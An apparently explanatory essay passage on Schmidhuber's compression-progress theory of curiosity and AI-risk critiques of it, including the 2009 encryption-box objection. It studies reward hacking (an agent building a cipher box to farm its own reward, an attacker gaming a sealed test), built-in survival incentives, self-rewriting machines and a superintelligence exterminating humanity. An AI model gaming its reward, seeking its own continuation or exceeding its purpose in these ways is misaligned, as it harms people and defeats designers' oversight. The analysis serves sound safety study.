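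Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, worked out when a reward of this kind can be trusted. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people or programs optimise it.) They score the model on a "sealed audit", a fixed set of test data that the agent can neither choose nor alter. If E is the error on that test, the reward at each step is the old error minus the new one, and in the sum all the intermediate terms cancel:

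(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_{T−1} − E_T) = E₀ − E_T

Total reward therefore equals the real improvement from start to finish, whatever the agent did in between. With a finite test set, a model's score on that set can differ from its true score. Total reward can then exceed real improvement by at most twice the largest such difference among the models the agent could reach.

The guarantee fails if the reward doesn't count losses, because the agent can then earn reward by forgetting and relearning. It also fails if the agent chooses the data it is scored on. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, progress was between 29 and 30 on the agent's own data stream but about 0.73 on the sealed test.

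Schmidhuber's history meets only some of these conditions. The agent cannot gain by forgetting, because every test covers its whole history, but its own actions helped determine what that history contains. It really does save bits, but the savings may come from a part of the world that nobody else cares about, or from patterns that the agent produced itself.

Even a sealed test brings only modest benefits. Mittal and Gupta let a program divide its training time among 24 families of learnable grid puzzles and 8 families of pure noise. The program spent 50.4 per cent of its time on noise when rewarded for prediction error and 21.9 per cent when rewarded for progress on the sealed test. Random choice would have given 25 per cent. Accuracy on the puzzles was 33.8 per cent with the prediction-error reward, 38.7 with the sealed-test reward and 37.6 with random choice. In all 20 runs, an attacker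 allowed to query a 200-item test 8,000 times raised the score well beyond any real improvement, though simple precautions such as rounding the released scores stopped this. Mittal and Gupta call their result a measurement condition, "not a safety guarantee".

### Charging for running time

A compressor can be short and still useless if it takes centuries to reproduce the history. Schmidhuber therefore offers a second measure, which adds a charge for running time:

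C(p, h) = l(p) + log₂ τ(p, h)

Here l(p) is the length of the program in bits and τ is the time it takes to compute the history. If a program needs 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, its runtime adds 40 bits to its length. If the agent halves the runtime, it adds only 39 bits, the same reduction as shortening the program by one bit.

This exchange rate comes from Leonid Levin's universal search, which runs all possible programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. One extra bit therefore doubles the time a program takes to finish, as does doubling the number of steps it needs.

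The formula penalizes running time only slightly, so it gives a curious machine little reason to save computation. A program that is 10 bits shorter but takes 1,000 times as long scores about the same, which seems reasonable. But to save 2,000 bits, as in the robot's second improvement, the agent would accept a slowdown by a factor of 2²⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 600 digits. The practical limit has to come from Schmidhuber's separate requirement that a working compressor, including any improved version, keep up with the agent's sensors using a fixed number of instructions per second.

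### AIXI and the Gödel machine

Curiosity makes choosing actions unusually difficult because the reward from any source falls as the compressor learns. A good controller has to predict that fall, and standard reinforcement learning methods come with no guarantees in such cases. Schmidhuber proposes, as an ideal solution, AIXI with compression progress in place of external reward. AIXI then picks the plan with the most expected progress. The only condition is that the compressor is an ordinary, limited program, so that its progress can be computed.

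The resulting agent is odd because AIXI's own predictions are already as good as any can be, yet it chooses all its actions to teach a much weaker program inside it. Schmidhuber uses this uncomputable agent only as a standard for comparison. Hutter also designed a computable version of AIXI, but it may be slower than a practical program by an enormous constant factor.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that could remove such slowdowns by rewriting itself. It starts with any problem-solving method, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its utility function, the quantity it is to maximise. While the machine works, the searcher looks for a proof that a change to the code would increase the expected utility and that making the change now is better than continuing to search for another. When it finds such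 a proof, the machine makes the change, which may affect any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber calls these rewrites globally optimal because each proof must account for the alternatives. However, the machine cannot make improvements whose benefit it cannot prove.

If designers make compression progress the utility function, the machine rewrites itself to become a better discoverer. Each rewrite must satisfy its current utility function. The machine could weaken its curiosity only if it proved that doing so leads to more compression progress, so the drive would normally survive any number of rewrites. A fixed external goal would persist in the same way. In both cases the designers' initial choice matters a great deal, because the machine has no reason of its own to correct it.

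Like AIXI, the Gödel machine could in principle discover the value of curiosity from external reward alone. Schmidhuber still wants the drive built in because proofs of optimality leave out constant factors, which matter on a machine limited to, say, 10 trillion operations per second.

### Survival and harm in the formula

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007), an earlier version of the theory, already contains a feature that bears directly on safety. The sum of rewards takes into account the agent's remaining lifespan "and thus the possibility to extend it", so nobody has to program a wish to survive.

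How much an agent will give up to survive depends on how much weight it gives to future rewards. Suppose a robot saves 100 bits a day and its battery will fail in ten days. It could spend two days fitting a new battery, learning nothing during that time, to gain another hundred days. If all days count equally, as in Schmidhuber's formula, the new battery raises the robot's expected total from 1,000 bits to 10,800. If each day counts 20 per cent less than the day before, the new battery lowers the total from about 446 to 320, so the robot keeps the old one. In 2010 Schmidhuber advised against such discounting because it distorts the real rewards.

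A task that ends, such as delivering one parcel, gives an agent no reason to continue afterwards, but a curious agent can expect to gain from continuing as long as it has something new to learn.

The second feature is the possibility, which Schmidhuber sets aside, that curiosity may "kill the cat", meaning that the agent may lose some of its own external reward. Harm to bystanders affects the agent's total reward only if somebody has set up an external reward that falls when they are hurt.

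### Adding rewards or satisfying needs

Schmidhuber lets designers combine external and intrinsic reward with any function, and his example is addition. But the two rewards have different units. Compression progress is measured in bits, while the designers choose the scale of the external reward. If they set a delivery at 100 points, one discovery that yields 60,000 bits of progress counts as much as 600 deliveries. They would have to rescale one of the rewards, and discoveries vary so much in size that no single factor would suit them all.

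His description in words also differs from the formula. He writes that the controller seeks novelty when external reward is absent or when it has no known way to get more of it. That would give the task strict priority over curiosity. The formula adds the two rewards, so neither has priority. This difference matters more for safety than the choice of compressor, because under strict priority a penalty for hurting people would outweigh any discovery.

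Other designers made the wish to know more one need among several. In the Psi theory, which the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed in the 1990s, an agent has needs such as energy, freedom from damage, company, competence and certainty. Each resembles a tank with a target level. Correct predictions fill the tank for certainty, while surprises and unfamiliar things drain it. The further a level falls below its target, the stronger the agent's urge to restore it. The agent chooses what to do based on how strong each urge is and how likely it is to succeed in satisfying it. In 2011 Zhenhua Cai, Ben Goertzel and colleagues presented OpenPsi, a version of Dörner's model for OpenCog, the open-source general intelligence project that Goertzel leads. OpenPsi steers OpenCog's behaviour by trying to keep each need within a set range.

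Suppose an agent has a target of 0.8 for both certainty and energy, and its certainty is now 0.6 and its energy 0.7. If the chances of success are equal, the agent explores first. Once certainty reaches 0.8, it loses the urge to explore, however much is left to learn, and recharges. An agent that adds up compression progress has no level at which it is satisfied, and it recharges because an empty battery would end its discoveries.

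A need that can be satisfied seems the safer design because it limits how much exploring is worth to the agent. But needs come back, so an agent that plans far ahead may still try to secure a permanent means of satisfying them. A need for certainty also differs from a need to learn, because the agent can meet it by staying in familiar places or by removing whatever makes its surroundings hard to predict, which could include people, whereas an agent driven by compression progress gains nothing from a world with no surprises.

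### Art, science and jokes

Schmidhuber explains much of human culture by the same drive. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down but shortens the record of every falling apple. Einstein's theory saved more bits by accounting for deviations from Newton's law. A good song is unfamiliar enough to contain a new pattern but familiar enough for the listener to find it quickly. A joke connects well-known ideas so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than its parts do separately. Scientists write down the regularity they have found, while someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to say what became simpler.

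The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Schmidhuber presents a drawing of a woman's face built on a simple geometric grid, which some viewers call beautiful, and one of a butterfly made of circular arcs. He recalls grinning in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling, and seeing the same grin on his small daughter when she first stood up. The most systematic support is Baldi and Itti's 2005 work on where people look. Schmidhuber also proposed a direct test of the theory but did not report running it. People would rate their enjoyment while learning to predict a sequence, and the experimenters would check whether enjoyment peaks when predictions improve fastest.

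Even if the theory is right about people, their behavior is a poor guide to how an agent with only this drive would act. Human scientists also feel hunger, affection and fear of punishment, and they work under laws that others enforce.

### Curiosity and self-improvement in 2026

Compression progress measures how interesting something was only after the agent has spent the effort of learning it. Schmidhuber now treats this practical drawback as a major obstacle. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore redefine interestingness as the progress an agent can still expect, and ask whether past progress predicts it.

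As a search for the shortest description of some data moves on to more complex models, the length of the best description found so far stays level for long stretches and drops when the search finds a new regularity. For data drawn from either of two standard random sources, it has been proved that the chance of another drop roughly halves with every further bit of model complexity searched without success. After ten such bits, it is about a thousandth of what it was. The recency of the last drop matters far more than its size, so an agent should turn to whatever gave it the latest insight and abandon what has stopped yielding any. If the source instead favours data that fast programs can produce, the agent can expect almost no further progress. The theorems measure effort on a scale that no physical computer could follow for long, but experiments with three simple kinds of program showed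 the same trends.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber want such a forecast to guide systems that improve themselves by learning from tasks they create. They write that this cycle must be fully autonomous, without people filtering the data or planning the lessons. They also doubt that a language model's estimate of what people find interesting will be enough, because a machine may learn nothing from something that would teach a person. Curiosity would then determine what the system learns next, and people would lose a chance to intervene.

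Schmidhuber's note *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (September 2026) lists curiosity as one part of a larger programme, alongside self-modifying programs, networks that change their own weights, and the Gödel machine. Recursive self-improvement means that a system also improves the methods by which it improves itself. The aim is to build machines "without any limits other than the limits of computability and physics".

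*Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020), an earlier version of the note, explains how curiosity contributed to a 1997 system with two betting modules. Changes to the system's program survived if they increased the rate of reward. Part of that reward came from one module surprising the other, so curiosity helped select the system's self-modifications as well as its experiments. PowerPlay, a 2011 design, repeatedly searches for the simplest problem it cannot yet solve and learns to solve it, adding skills without a teacher.

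Companies are now pursuing the same aim. According to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), Schmidhuber joined the Tokyo company in September as chief scientific advisor and will be involved in its laboratory for recursive self-improvement. In his note, he adds that full self-improvement will require self-improving hardware in the physical world, as well as software. Such a system would need materials, energy and factories to pursue its drive, whereas the agents of the 1990s needed only a share of a computer's time.

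## The 2009 objection: encrypted data with the key revealed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised the objection about encrypted messages in 2009. He put it to Schmidhuber in person after a talk. He and his colleagues have retold the story several times since to show that the best way for a machine to achieve an attractive goal can be one that nobody wanted.

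### The exchange and its retellings

The Singularity Institute held its Singularity Summit in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009. The institute announced in a press release that Schmidhuber would discuss "the mathematical essence of beauty and creativity" (Singularity Institute, 2009). He spoke on the first day, under the title "Compression Progress: The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity, Creativity, Art, Science, Music, Humor".

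A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk live. According to the post, Schmidhuber told jokes, outlined how a person could store a lifetime of sensory data, and described a bored robot in a dark room. He then discussed music and caricature, mentioning an artist who could capture Barack Obama's face in five lines. The blogger thought Schmidhuber had mistaken a useful metaphor for a scientific truth. The post mentions no proposal about what goal to give a powerful machine, and no questions from the audience. A writer for Discover, who liked the talk better than almost any other, also remembered it for its arguments about novelty and patterns.

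In *AI Alignment*, MIRI's transcript of a talk he gave at Stanford in 2016, Yudkowsky remembers a bolder claim. He says Schmidhuber had come up with "the one true utility function", which was to increase the compression of data from the environment. Schmidhuber's reason, in this account, was that science and art both do this. Yudkowsky recalls agreeing about science during the questions, then adding that one could score far higher by building something that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and afterwards reveals the key.

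*Unforeseen maximum*, an article on Arbital, a website for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, describes Schmidhuber as proposing the "best and most moral utility function for an AI". *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes to him the view that the one overriding goal of superintelligent machines should be to find simple explanations for everything they have seen.

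All these accounts come from Yudkowsky's side. The Stanford version is also a comic anecdote, told seven years later to warn students against proposing goals of this kind. Schmidhuber's writing from the period fits that version poorly. On his web page *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, the agent's total reward combines curiosity with external reward, and he presents the theory as an account of creativity and a way to build artificial scientists and artists. He may have gone further on stage or in reply to a question. The page lists a 40-minute original recording of the talk, which is better evidence of what he said than these accounts.

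There is independent evidence that the objection dates from 2009. Moshe Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits it to Steve Rayhawk, citing a personal communication from that year, and thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussion. Looks does not mention Yudkowsky, and it is unclear who had the idea first. None of these accounts includes an answer from Schmidhuber. One can still test the objection without knowing exactly what he proposed, because it concerns the reward formula he had already published.

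### How the device works

A stream cipher, a common type of encryption, stretches a short key into a long sequence of random-looking bits and flips each bit of the message where the sequence has a 1. Anyone with the key can reproduce the sequence and flip the same bits back. If the message is all zeros, the encrypted message is identical to the sequence. Yudkowsky's example is therefore the same as Rayhawk's, which has no message, only a pseudorandom number generator (a program that stretches a short "seed" into random-looking numbers).

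An agent that wanted compression progress could use such a cipher like this:

1. The agent builds a box that contains a cipher program and a source of physical randomness, such as electrical noise.
2. The box draws a key of 128 random bits and keeps it hidden.
3. It encrypts a million zeros and sends the result to the agent, which stores it.
4. It shows the agent the key.
5. The agent replaces the million stored bits with the key and a reference to the cipher program, and receives the saving as reward.
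6. The box draws a new key, and the process starts again.

The randomness has to come from outside the agent. If the agent chose the key itself, its history would already contain the key, and the million bits would be compressible from the start. This is why the Arbital version has external objects that generate their own secrets. The agent still designed the box and knows exactly what it does, so it isn't deceiving itself.

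In step 3, even a very good compressor fails to find the pattern. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proved this for any program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. To encode n bits from a secure generator, the best such program needs on average more than

n − 2 − nε

bits, where ε is the tiny advantage that a program of this kind can have in telling the generator's output from coin tosses. If ε is negligible, a million bits of output take more than 999,998 bits to store. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved, although modern cryptography depends on it.

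The cipher with the right key is a short, fast program for the stream, but the agent cannot find it because there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

### What the key is worth

Looks pointed out that the size of the reward depends on how the agent penalizes running time and on which programs it can find. The table shows how many bits an agent needs to encode the stream before and after it learns the key. It leaves out the length of the cipher program, which the agent needs to store only once.

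| Agent | Cost before | Cost after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited computing power, running time free | 1,000,000 | 128 | 999,872 |
| Unlimited computing power, running time free | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| Unlimited computing power, logarithmic charge for time | 263 | 148 | 115 |
| Limited computing power, logarithmic charge for time | 1,000,020 | 148 | 999,872 |

An agent with unlimited computing power can compress the stream without being given the key. It can store the first 128 bits or so, together with a program that tries every key until one reproduces those bits and then uses that key to generate the rest. This description is about as short as the key, so revealing the key later does not shorten it.

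Schmidhuber's second measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, which slightly increases the total for the search. Testing 2¹²⁸ keys against 128 bits each takes about 2¹³⁵ steps, so the total is 128 + 135 = 263 bits. With the key, the agent can produce the stream in about a million steps, or 2²⁰, for a total of 128 + 20 = 148 bits. The key therefore reduces the total by 115 bits.

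Looks gives a smaller figure for this case, the logarithm of the key's length, or 7 bits for a 128-bit key. That figure applies to a much longer stream of 2¹²⁸ bits. Writing out such a stream takes 2¹²⁸ steps even with the key, so the time penalty falls only from 135 bits to 128. By either calculation, the agent would have little reason to build the box.

But no real agent can carry out the search. At 10 trillion steps per second, 2¹³⁵ steps would take about 10²⁰ years, some ten billion times the age of the universe. Looks points out that Schmidhuber intended his principle for agents with limited computing power. Until such an agent sees the key, it has to store the stream bit by bit. The time penalty then adds 20 bits both before and after the key arrives, because writing out a million bits takes about a million steps in either case. The two penalties cancel, so the reward is the same as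 it would be without them.

A heavier penalty on running time would not help either. The agent can quickly expand the key into a million bits, so its new description of the stream is both short and fast. Finding the key would be slow, but the box reveals it. Penalizing the computation spent on learning, as in Schmidhuber's betting modules, would even make the box more attractive, since a real discovery may take months of computation, while copying down a key takes almost none.

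The box also gives nearly the highest reward that any activity could. An agent's total compression progress cannot exceed the original size of its data in bits, and the box yields 99.987 per cent of that maximum. If the agent can take in only a limited number of bits per second, no other data could beat the box by more than about one part in 8,000, and a longer stream for each key would narrow that gap. Observations of the natural world yield much less, because cameras and microphones pick up real noise that cannot be compressed. An agent that learned to compress raw photographs as well as Chinchilla 70B did would save less than 57 per cent of the bits.

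### Why the agent does not get bored

Boredom, which is supposed to move Schmidhuber's agents from one discovery to the next, only moves this agent from one of the box's streams to the next. Each stream has a new random key, which neither the old keys nor complete knowledge of the cipher helps to predict. After a thousand keys, the agent has earned almost a billion bits and can expect 999,872 more from the next one.

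An agent that discovers the law of gravity saves bits on every falling apple it has seen, but later apples then take few bits to store, so little reward is left to gain. The more widely a discovery applies, the more it reduces future reward. A key, by contrast, applies to only one stream, so the next stream still takes its full length to store. The formula therefore gives unlimited total reward to an agent that keeps acquiring knowledge it can never use again.

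Knowing in advance what will happen also doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because compression progress is the difference between two file sizes, which is the same whether or not the agent foresees it. The agent won't soon run out of memory either, provided it discards each stream after compressing it. At one key per second, a year of keys takes up about half a gigabyte.

The newer version of the theory still has this problem. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider an object especially interesting when it lets the agent shorten its description of what it has already stored. A key that shrinks a million stored bits to 128 is an extreme example. Their rule of favouring the latest source of progress also favours the box, since it produced progress a second ago.

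They consider the worry that such a forecast leaves out what the data are about. They answer that an experienced agent can build its knowledge of the subject into its prior, the probabilities it assigns before examining the data. It might, for example, expect slow but steady progress from a mathematical proof and an early end to progress from noise. But a prior describes how much the agent expects to learn, and an agent with long experience of the box would correctly expect to gain a great deal from it.

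Encrypted data also conflict with an assumption behind the forecasts. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think it reasonable to assume that a well-calibrated learner stays close to the shortest description that can reproduce the data within a given running time. By that standard, the stream had a description of about 128 bits from the beginning, so learning the key is no progress. For a real agent, learning the key shortens the description from a million bits to about 128. The results differ because the theory accounts for the time a program takes to run but not the time needed to find it, and encryption relies on that search taking a long time.

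### Weighting the data by importance

Looks's own remedy is to count compression progress on some kinds of data more than on others. In symbols, the reward becomes

r = Σ w_i · (bits saved on data of kind i)

where w_i is the importance of each kind. Progress on the output of a random number generator would have a weight of zero, while progress on human faces or the knowledge in books would have a positive weight. Looks calls this weighted compression progress and admits that it is less elegant than the original, though perhaps more practical.

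The weight of the box's data must be exactly zero. If the box produces one stream per second and its data have a weight of 0.001, the agent still earns about 1,000 units per second from it. A discovery that saves 60,000 bits of data with a weight of 1 then earns the agent about as much as one minute with the box.

The agent may also find a different box whose output counts as important data. A program that draws realistic portraits from a random seed could produce a million-bit picture, show it to the agent and then reveal the seed. Even if the agent's compressor could already halve the size of any portrait, learning the seed would save another half a million bits each time, and these savings would get full weight because the pictures show human faces. Arbital lists this as a general difficulty. If designers add a penalty to rule out one unwanted solution, the next best solution is often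 a very similar one that the penalty doesn't cover.

A weighting good enough to prevent this would have to distinguish knowledge that people care about from imitations of it. The designers would then need to describe what matters to people, a task that a single principle of curiosity seemed to make unnecessary. That task is especially hard if human values do not reduce to a single value. The weights would also function much like a fixed external goal. An agent rewarded only for understanding diseases would still be curious, but about a subject its designers chose.

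Looks thinks people already have such weights. On this view, they care about faces and relationships from the start, and even music and mathematics grow out of bodily experience. If Looks is right, human curiosity comes with weights that the formula lacks, which is one more reason not to infer from human art and science what a machine would do with the formula alone.

Looks adds a second difference, which concerns patience. An agent that discounts time consistently reduces the value of a reward by the same factor for each day of delay. People and many animals instead seem to value a reward r after a delay of t days at roughly r/(1 + t). Suppose a person can have 60 units of pleasure in ten days or 100 in twelve. Today these are worth 60/11, or about 5.5, and 100/13, or about 7.7, so the person plans to wait. On the tenth day they are worth 60 and about 33, so the person takes the 60. Looks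 suggests that people therefore most enjoy works that reveal their patterns slowly and cannot be used up all at once. A machine that plans consistently does not need to be protected from changing its mind in this way, so it has no special reason to prefer a difficult painting to a box that delivers a reward every second.

### Forbidding the agent to make its own data

Another reply is that the goal is sound and the mistake is letting the agent create the data it is scored on. An agent that had to learn from the world without altering it could not build the box.

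Schmidhuber deliberately gives the agent this freedom. The abstract of *Driven by Compression Progress* defines curiosity as a desire "to create or discover" regular data that are new to the observer. He wants his theory to explain composers and painters, who make their own data, as well as physicists. Scientists also make data when they run experiments. A robot that pushes a ball to see how it rolls causes the observation it learns from, as does the agent with the box. If the agent got no reward for data that its own actions had affected, it would have no reason to act.

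Designers could instead test the agent with a sealed audit like Mittal and Gupta's, where the keys would not raise its score. But the drive would no longer be open-ended, because the designers would have to decide what the test contains, and the agent's curiosity would eventually run out once it had learned what it could about a fixed test.

One could also try to reward the structure in the data instead of the number of bits saved. Finzi and colleagues propose such a measure, "epiplexity", to help developers choose training data. It is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a time limit, excluding the bits that the program cannot predict. Millions of zeros have almost no epiplexity because a tiny program describes them. A secure generator's output also has almost none, because the best available program treats it as random. An agent rewarded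 only for new structure would learn the cipher once and gain almost no reward from each further key.

However, the same researchers show that a computer can create structure as well as apparent randomness. In the Game of Life, a few simple rules for switching cells on a grid on and off produce many kinds of objects that move and collide in predictable ways. An observer with too little computing power to simulate every cell can learn how these objects behave, and its model will be more complex than the rules. Given only the rules of chess and Go, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play both games better than any person by playing against itself. An agent rewarded for finding structure could therefore invent and study one artificial world after another without taking any interest in the actual world or the people in it.

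### An unforeseen maximum

The Arbital article describes the general form of the mistake. A designer has a formula U for the machine and a separate, unwritten standard V for what is good. The designer considers several things the machine might do and finds that art and science score highest on U and also do well by V. But the machine has options the designer didn't consider. If one of them scores higher on U, the machine will prefer it, however badly it does by V.

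A badly specified fixed external goal fails in the same way. Yudkowsky told the story at Stanford alongside one about an imaginary machine that maximises smiles, which begins by making people happy and ends by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. The objection shows that designers cannot rely on curiosity alone to lead to art and science, but it does not show that curiosity is worse than a badly specified fixed external goal.

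Tests on weaker agents may give no warning. Arbital notes that a machine may have fewer options during development than it has later. The robot dog on its play mat could not have built a cipher machine, whatever its reward. An agent with the same drive might do useful science for years because science was the best source of compression progress within its reach, then stop once it could build a better source. Designers might try to prevent this by limiting the agent to approved kinds of behaviour or by making it stop at a good enough result. Arbital mentions both approaches but cautions that a good enough score on U may still be bad by V.

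The 2025 supplement applies the argument to a superintelligent machine, which could surround itself with an enormous number of devices that generate complicated observations from a seed and then reveal the seed. The machine would gain simple explanations thousands or millions of times faster than by keeping people alive and talking to them. The supplement attributes the oversight to a failure of imagination and suggests that Schmidhuber probably never asked how a machine with his goal could get as much as possible of what it wanted. This is not entirely fair, because he had considered two obvious candidates for an easy reward, the dark room and the screen of white noise, and his formula excludes both. The box still earns reward under the formula because its output looks like noise when it arrives and is as regular as the dark room once the agent has the key.

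The supplement cites an example from biology as evidence that optimisation can have ugly results. Some biologists had expected natural selection to produce animals that restrain their own numbers for the good of the group. In the late 1970s, Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that rewarded groups for slow growth. None of the beetles learned to eat less. Some became worse at laying eggs or took longer to mature, and others took to eating larvae. The experiment is a good reason not to expect optimisation to produce results that people find appealing, but it isn't evidence about how likely a machine is to discover the cipher.

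The supplement's argument shows that a compression-seeking machine would not need people as a source of interesting data. Whether it would harm them depends on what else it needs. One fast box can supply as many bits as the machine's sensors can take in, so a second box is useless without more sensors to read it and more computing power to process what they record. A machine that did not seek more sensors could sit beside its box indefinitely. Its owners would get no use from it, but it would not harm anyone else as long as nobody tried to take the box away.

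## How early writers on AI risk placed curiosity

Yudkowsky had been arguing about curious machines for nine years by the time he heard Schmidhuber speak in New York. He held that a safe machine needs curiosity only as a means to something else.

### Curiosity as a subgoal

In September 2000, members of a futurist mailing list had a long discussion titled *Why would AI want to be friendly?* Michael Lorrey, in a message quoted by Yudkowsky (2000), assumed that any superintelligence would be curious. Another member, writing as Zero Powers, thought this would cause trouble, because a superintelligence would be content to grant human wishes only if it had almost no curiosity. Yet building one without curiosity seemed impossible to Zero Powers, because people would have to feed it everything it knew. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would seek knowledge to grant the wishes better.

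At the end of the month, Yudkowsky returned to the point, writing that curiosity is a reasonable "subgoal of Friendliness" and therefore needs no motive force of its own. When a member called Emlyn asked how that could work, Yudkowsky replied that a machine needs curiosity to learn, that learning makes it better at manipulating reality, and that this lets it be Friendly more efficiently. Eugene Leitl objected that it could also do the opposite more efficiently: "A totally impotent devil is not much of a devil." Leitl was right, and his objection applies to instrumental curiosity in general, which is only as safe as the final goal it serves.

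Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, turned the idea into a design. The machine's only final goal, or "supergoal", is Friendliness, which means acting in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. Everything else, including self-improvement, is a subgoal, which the machine pursues only as far as it expects the subgoal to lead to Friendliness. By the argument of 2000, curiosity falls under the same rule. A medical machine of this kind would order a blood test as long as the result might change the treatment. Once no result could change the treatment, the machine would have no reason to order the test, and nobody would have to switch its curiosity off.

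In Yudkowsky's design, a young machine may not yet understand why exploring is useful, so its programmers tell it that exploring leads to Friendliness, and it holds this as a belief. This partly answers Schmidhuber's worry that a machine might take too long to discover the value of curiosity. A belief also has an advantage over a built-in reward, since the machine can drop it when the evidence contradicts it. But Yudkowsky's design had not been built and needed a machine that could reason explicitly about its goals, while Schmidhuber already had agents running.

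*Creating Friendly AI* also describes a machine that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky has a sceptic tell this story to argue against a particular one-paragraph definition of Friendliness. He replies that the story is frightening only because everyone who hears it can tell that the behaviour is unfriendly. A machine that fully understood how people make that judgement might not need special rules against such behaviour. Unlike the machine in the story, which had one question to answer, a machine with an open-ended drive to learn would always have more.

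### When exploring stops paying

A machine that explores only as a means to another goal will eventually have explored enough. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives the example of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would put a lot of effort into finding better ways to gather material and make clips. As the search yielded less, it would spend less time thinking and more time producing, always by the best method it had found so far.

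A small example shows when the change comes. Suppose that a method of making paperclips can yield anything from 0 to 100 clips a day, with every value equally likely. Testing a new method takes one day, on which the machine makes nothing. If its best method so far yields b clips a day, and n days will remain after the test, the expected gain from the test is

n × (100 − b)² / 200

because the new method is better with probability (100 − b)/100, and the average improvement is then (100 − b)/2. The cost is the b clips that the machine could have made that day. With 100 days left and a method that yields 80, the gain is 200 clips and the cost 80, so the machine runs the test. With a method that yields 90, the gain is only 50 and the cost 90, so it stops testing for good.

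| Days left | Yield at which testing stops | Tests needed, on average | Share of time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | about 8 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 96 | about 23 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9 | about 700 | 0.07% |

With a longer future, the machine becomes more demanding but spends a smaller share of its time testing. An agent rewarded for information gain in the same factory would instead earn about 6.6 bits each time it learned a new method's yield to the nearest clip, and nothing for using a method it already knew. It would therefore keep testing for all million days and never make a paperclip.

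Tim Tyler, commenting on the essay, objected that Yudkowsky's machine stops exploring only because it has run out of things to find. He considers boredom a universal instrumental value, because any efficient searcher avoids revisiting places while most of the space is unexplored. The table does depend on the ceiling of 100 clips. If each day of research instead raised output by 1 per cent, without limit, the machine would give up one day's output and gain 1 per cent of it on every later day. Research would then be worthwhile as long as more than about 100 days remained. A machine with a million days ahead would spend 99.99 per cent of them on research.

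How long a machine with a fixed goal keeps exploring depends on how soon discoveries run out, which neither Tyler nor Yudkowsky could know. A machine built to make paperclips would explore ways to make them, but it would have no reason to look into anything that could not affect their number.

### Boredom as a human value

Yudkowsky wanted to know what a future run by such a machine would lack. He names boredom, which he defines as the wish for a steady supply of new insights, as one of three human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's value. The other two are sympathy and consciousness. Breathing and changing one's mind in response to evidence can be repeated for ever without becoming boring, but playing the same level of a video game cannot, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time.

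Yudkowsky describes the novel as something with a learnable element that earlier insights do not cover. This is close to Schmidhuber's idea of interestingness, although the essay does not mention him. They differ on what counts as repetition. Schmidhuber's formula rewards every new stream from the encryption box as a fresh discovery, but by Yudkowsky's standard the streams are repeats, like one game level in different colours. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens whose boredom is this easily relieved, and predicts that most of their civilisation would look repetitive to humans.

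In Yudkowsky's account, evolution made people explore because exploring helped their ancestors, but people came to want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex when they use birth control. The psychology abstract *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* similarly suggests that seeking information is so important for long-term reward that it may have acquired a value of its own, and that activities that yield no information may have come to feel boring. Human curiosity would then be an instrumental goal that became a final one. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect the same change in a machine designed for some other purpose, which has no such history.

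*Value is Fragile*, which he published eleven days later, describes minds that have all human values but one. A mind without boredom replays a single perfect experience forever. Another wants the feeling of discovery but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible. If it is, a machine driven by compression progress could be an example, since the formula counts the bits saved whether or not anyone enjoys saving them.

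The economist Robin Hanson doubted that most people want novelty in this sense. He pointed to those who are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and who want a new car or a promotion for the status rather than for anything they might learn. Yudkowsky replied that such lives are less repetitive than they look, because these people don't eat the same food every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. Tyler added that boredom is still partly instrumental in people, who mostly don't tire of food or sex. If Hanson and Tyler are right, love of novelty is a smaller part of human values than Yudkowsky thought, and much smaller than Schmidhuber's theory requires.

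Yudkowsky's view here can be reconciled with his claim in 2000 that curiosity needed no independent force, if people are the ones meant to enjoy the novelty. A Friendly machine could protect people's wish for new experiences because that wish is part of what is good for them, without being curious for its own sake. If designers make curiosity the machine's own final goal, the machine seeks novelty for itself, and nothing in the formula requires it to share its discoveries.

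### One principle for all values

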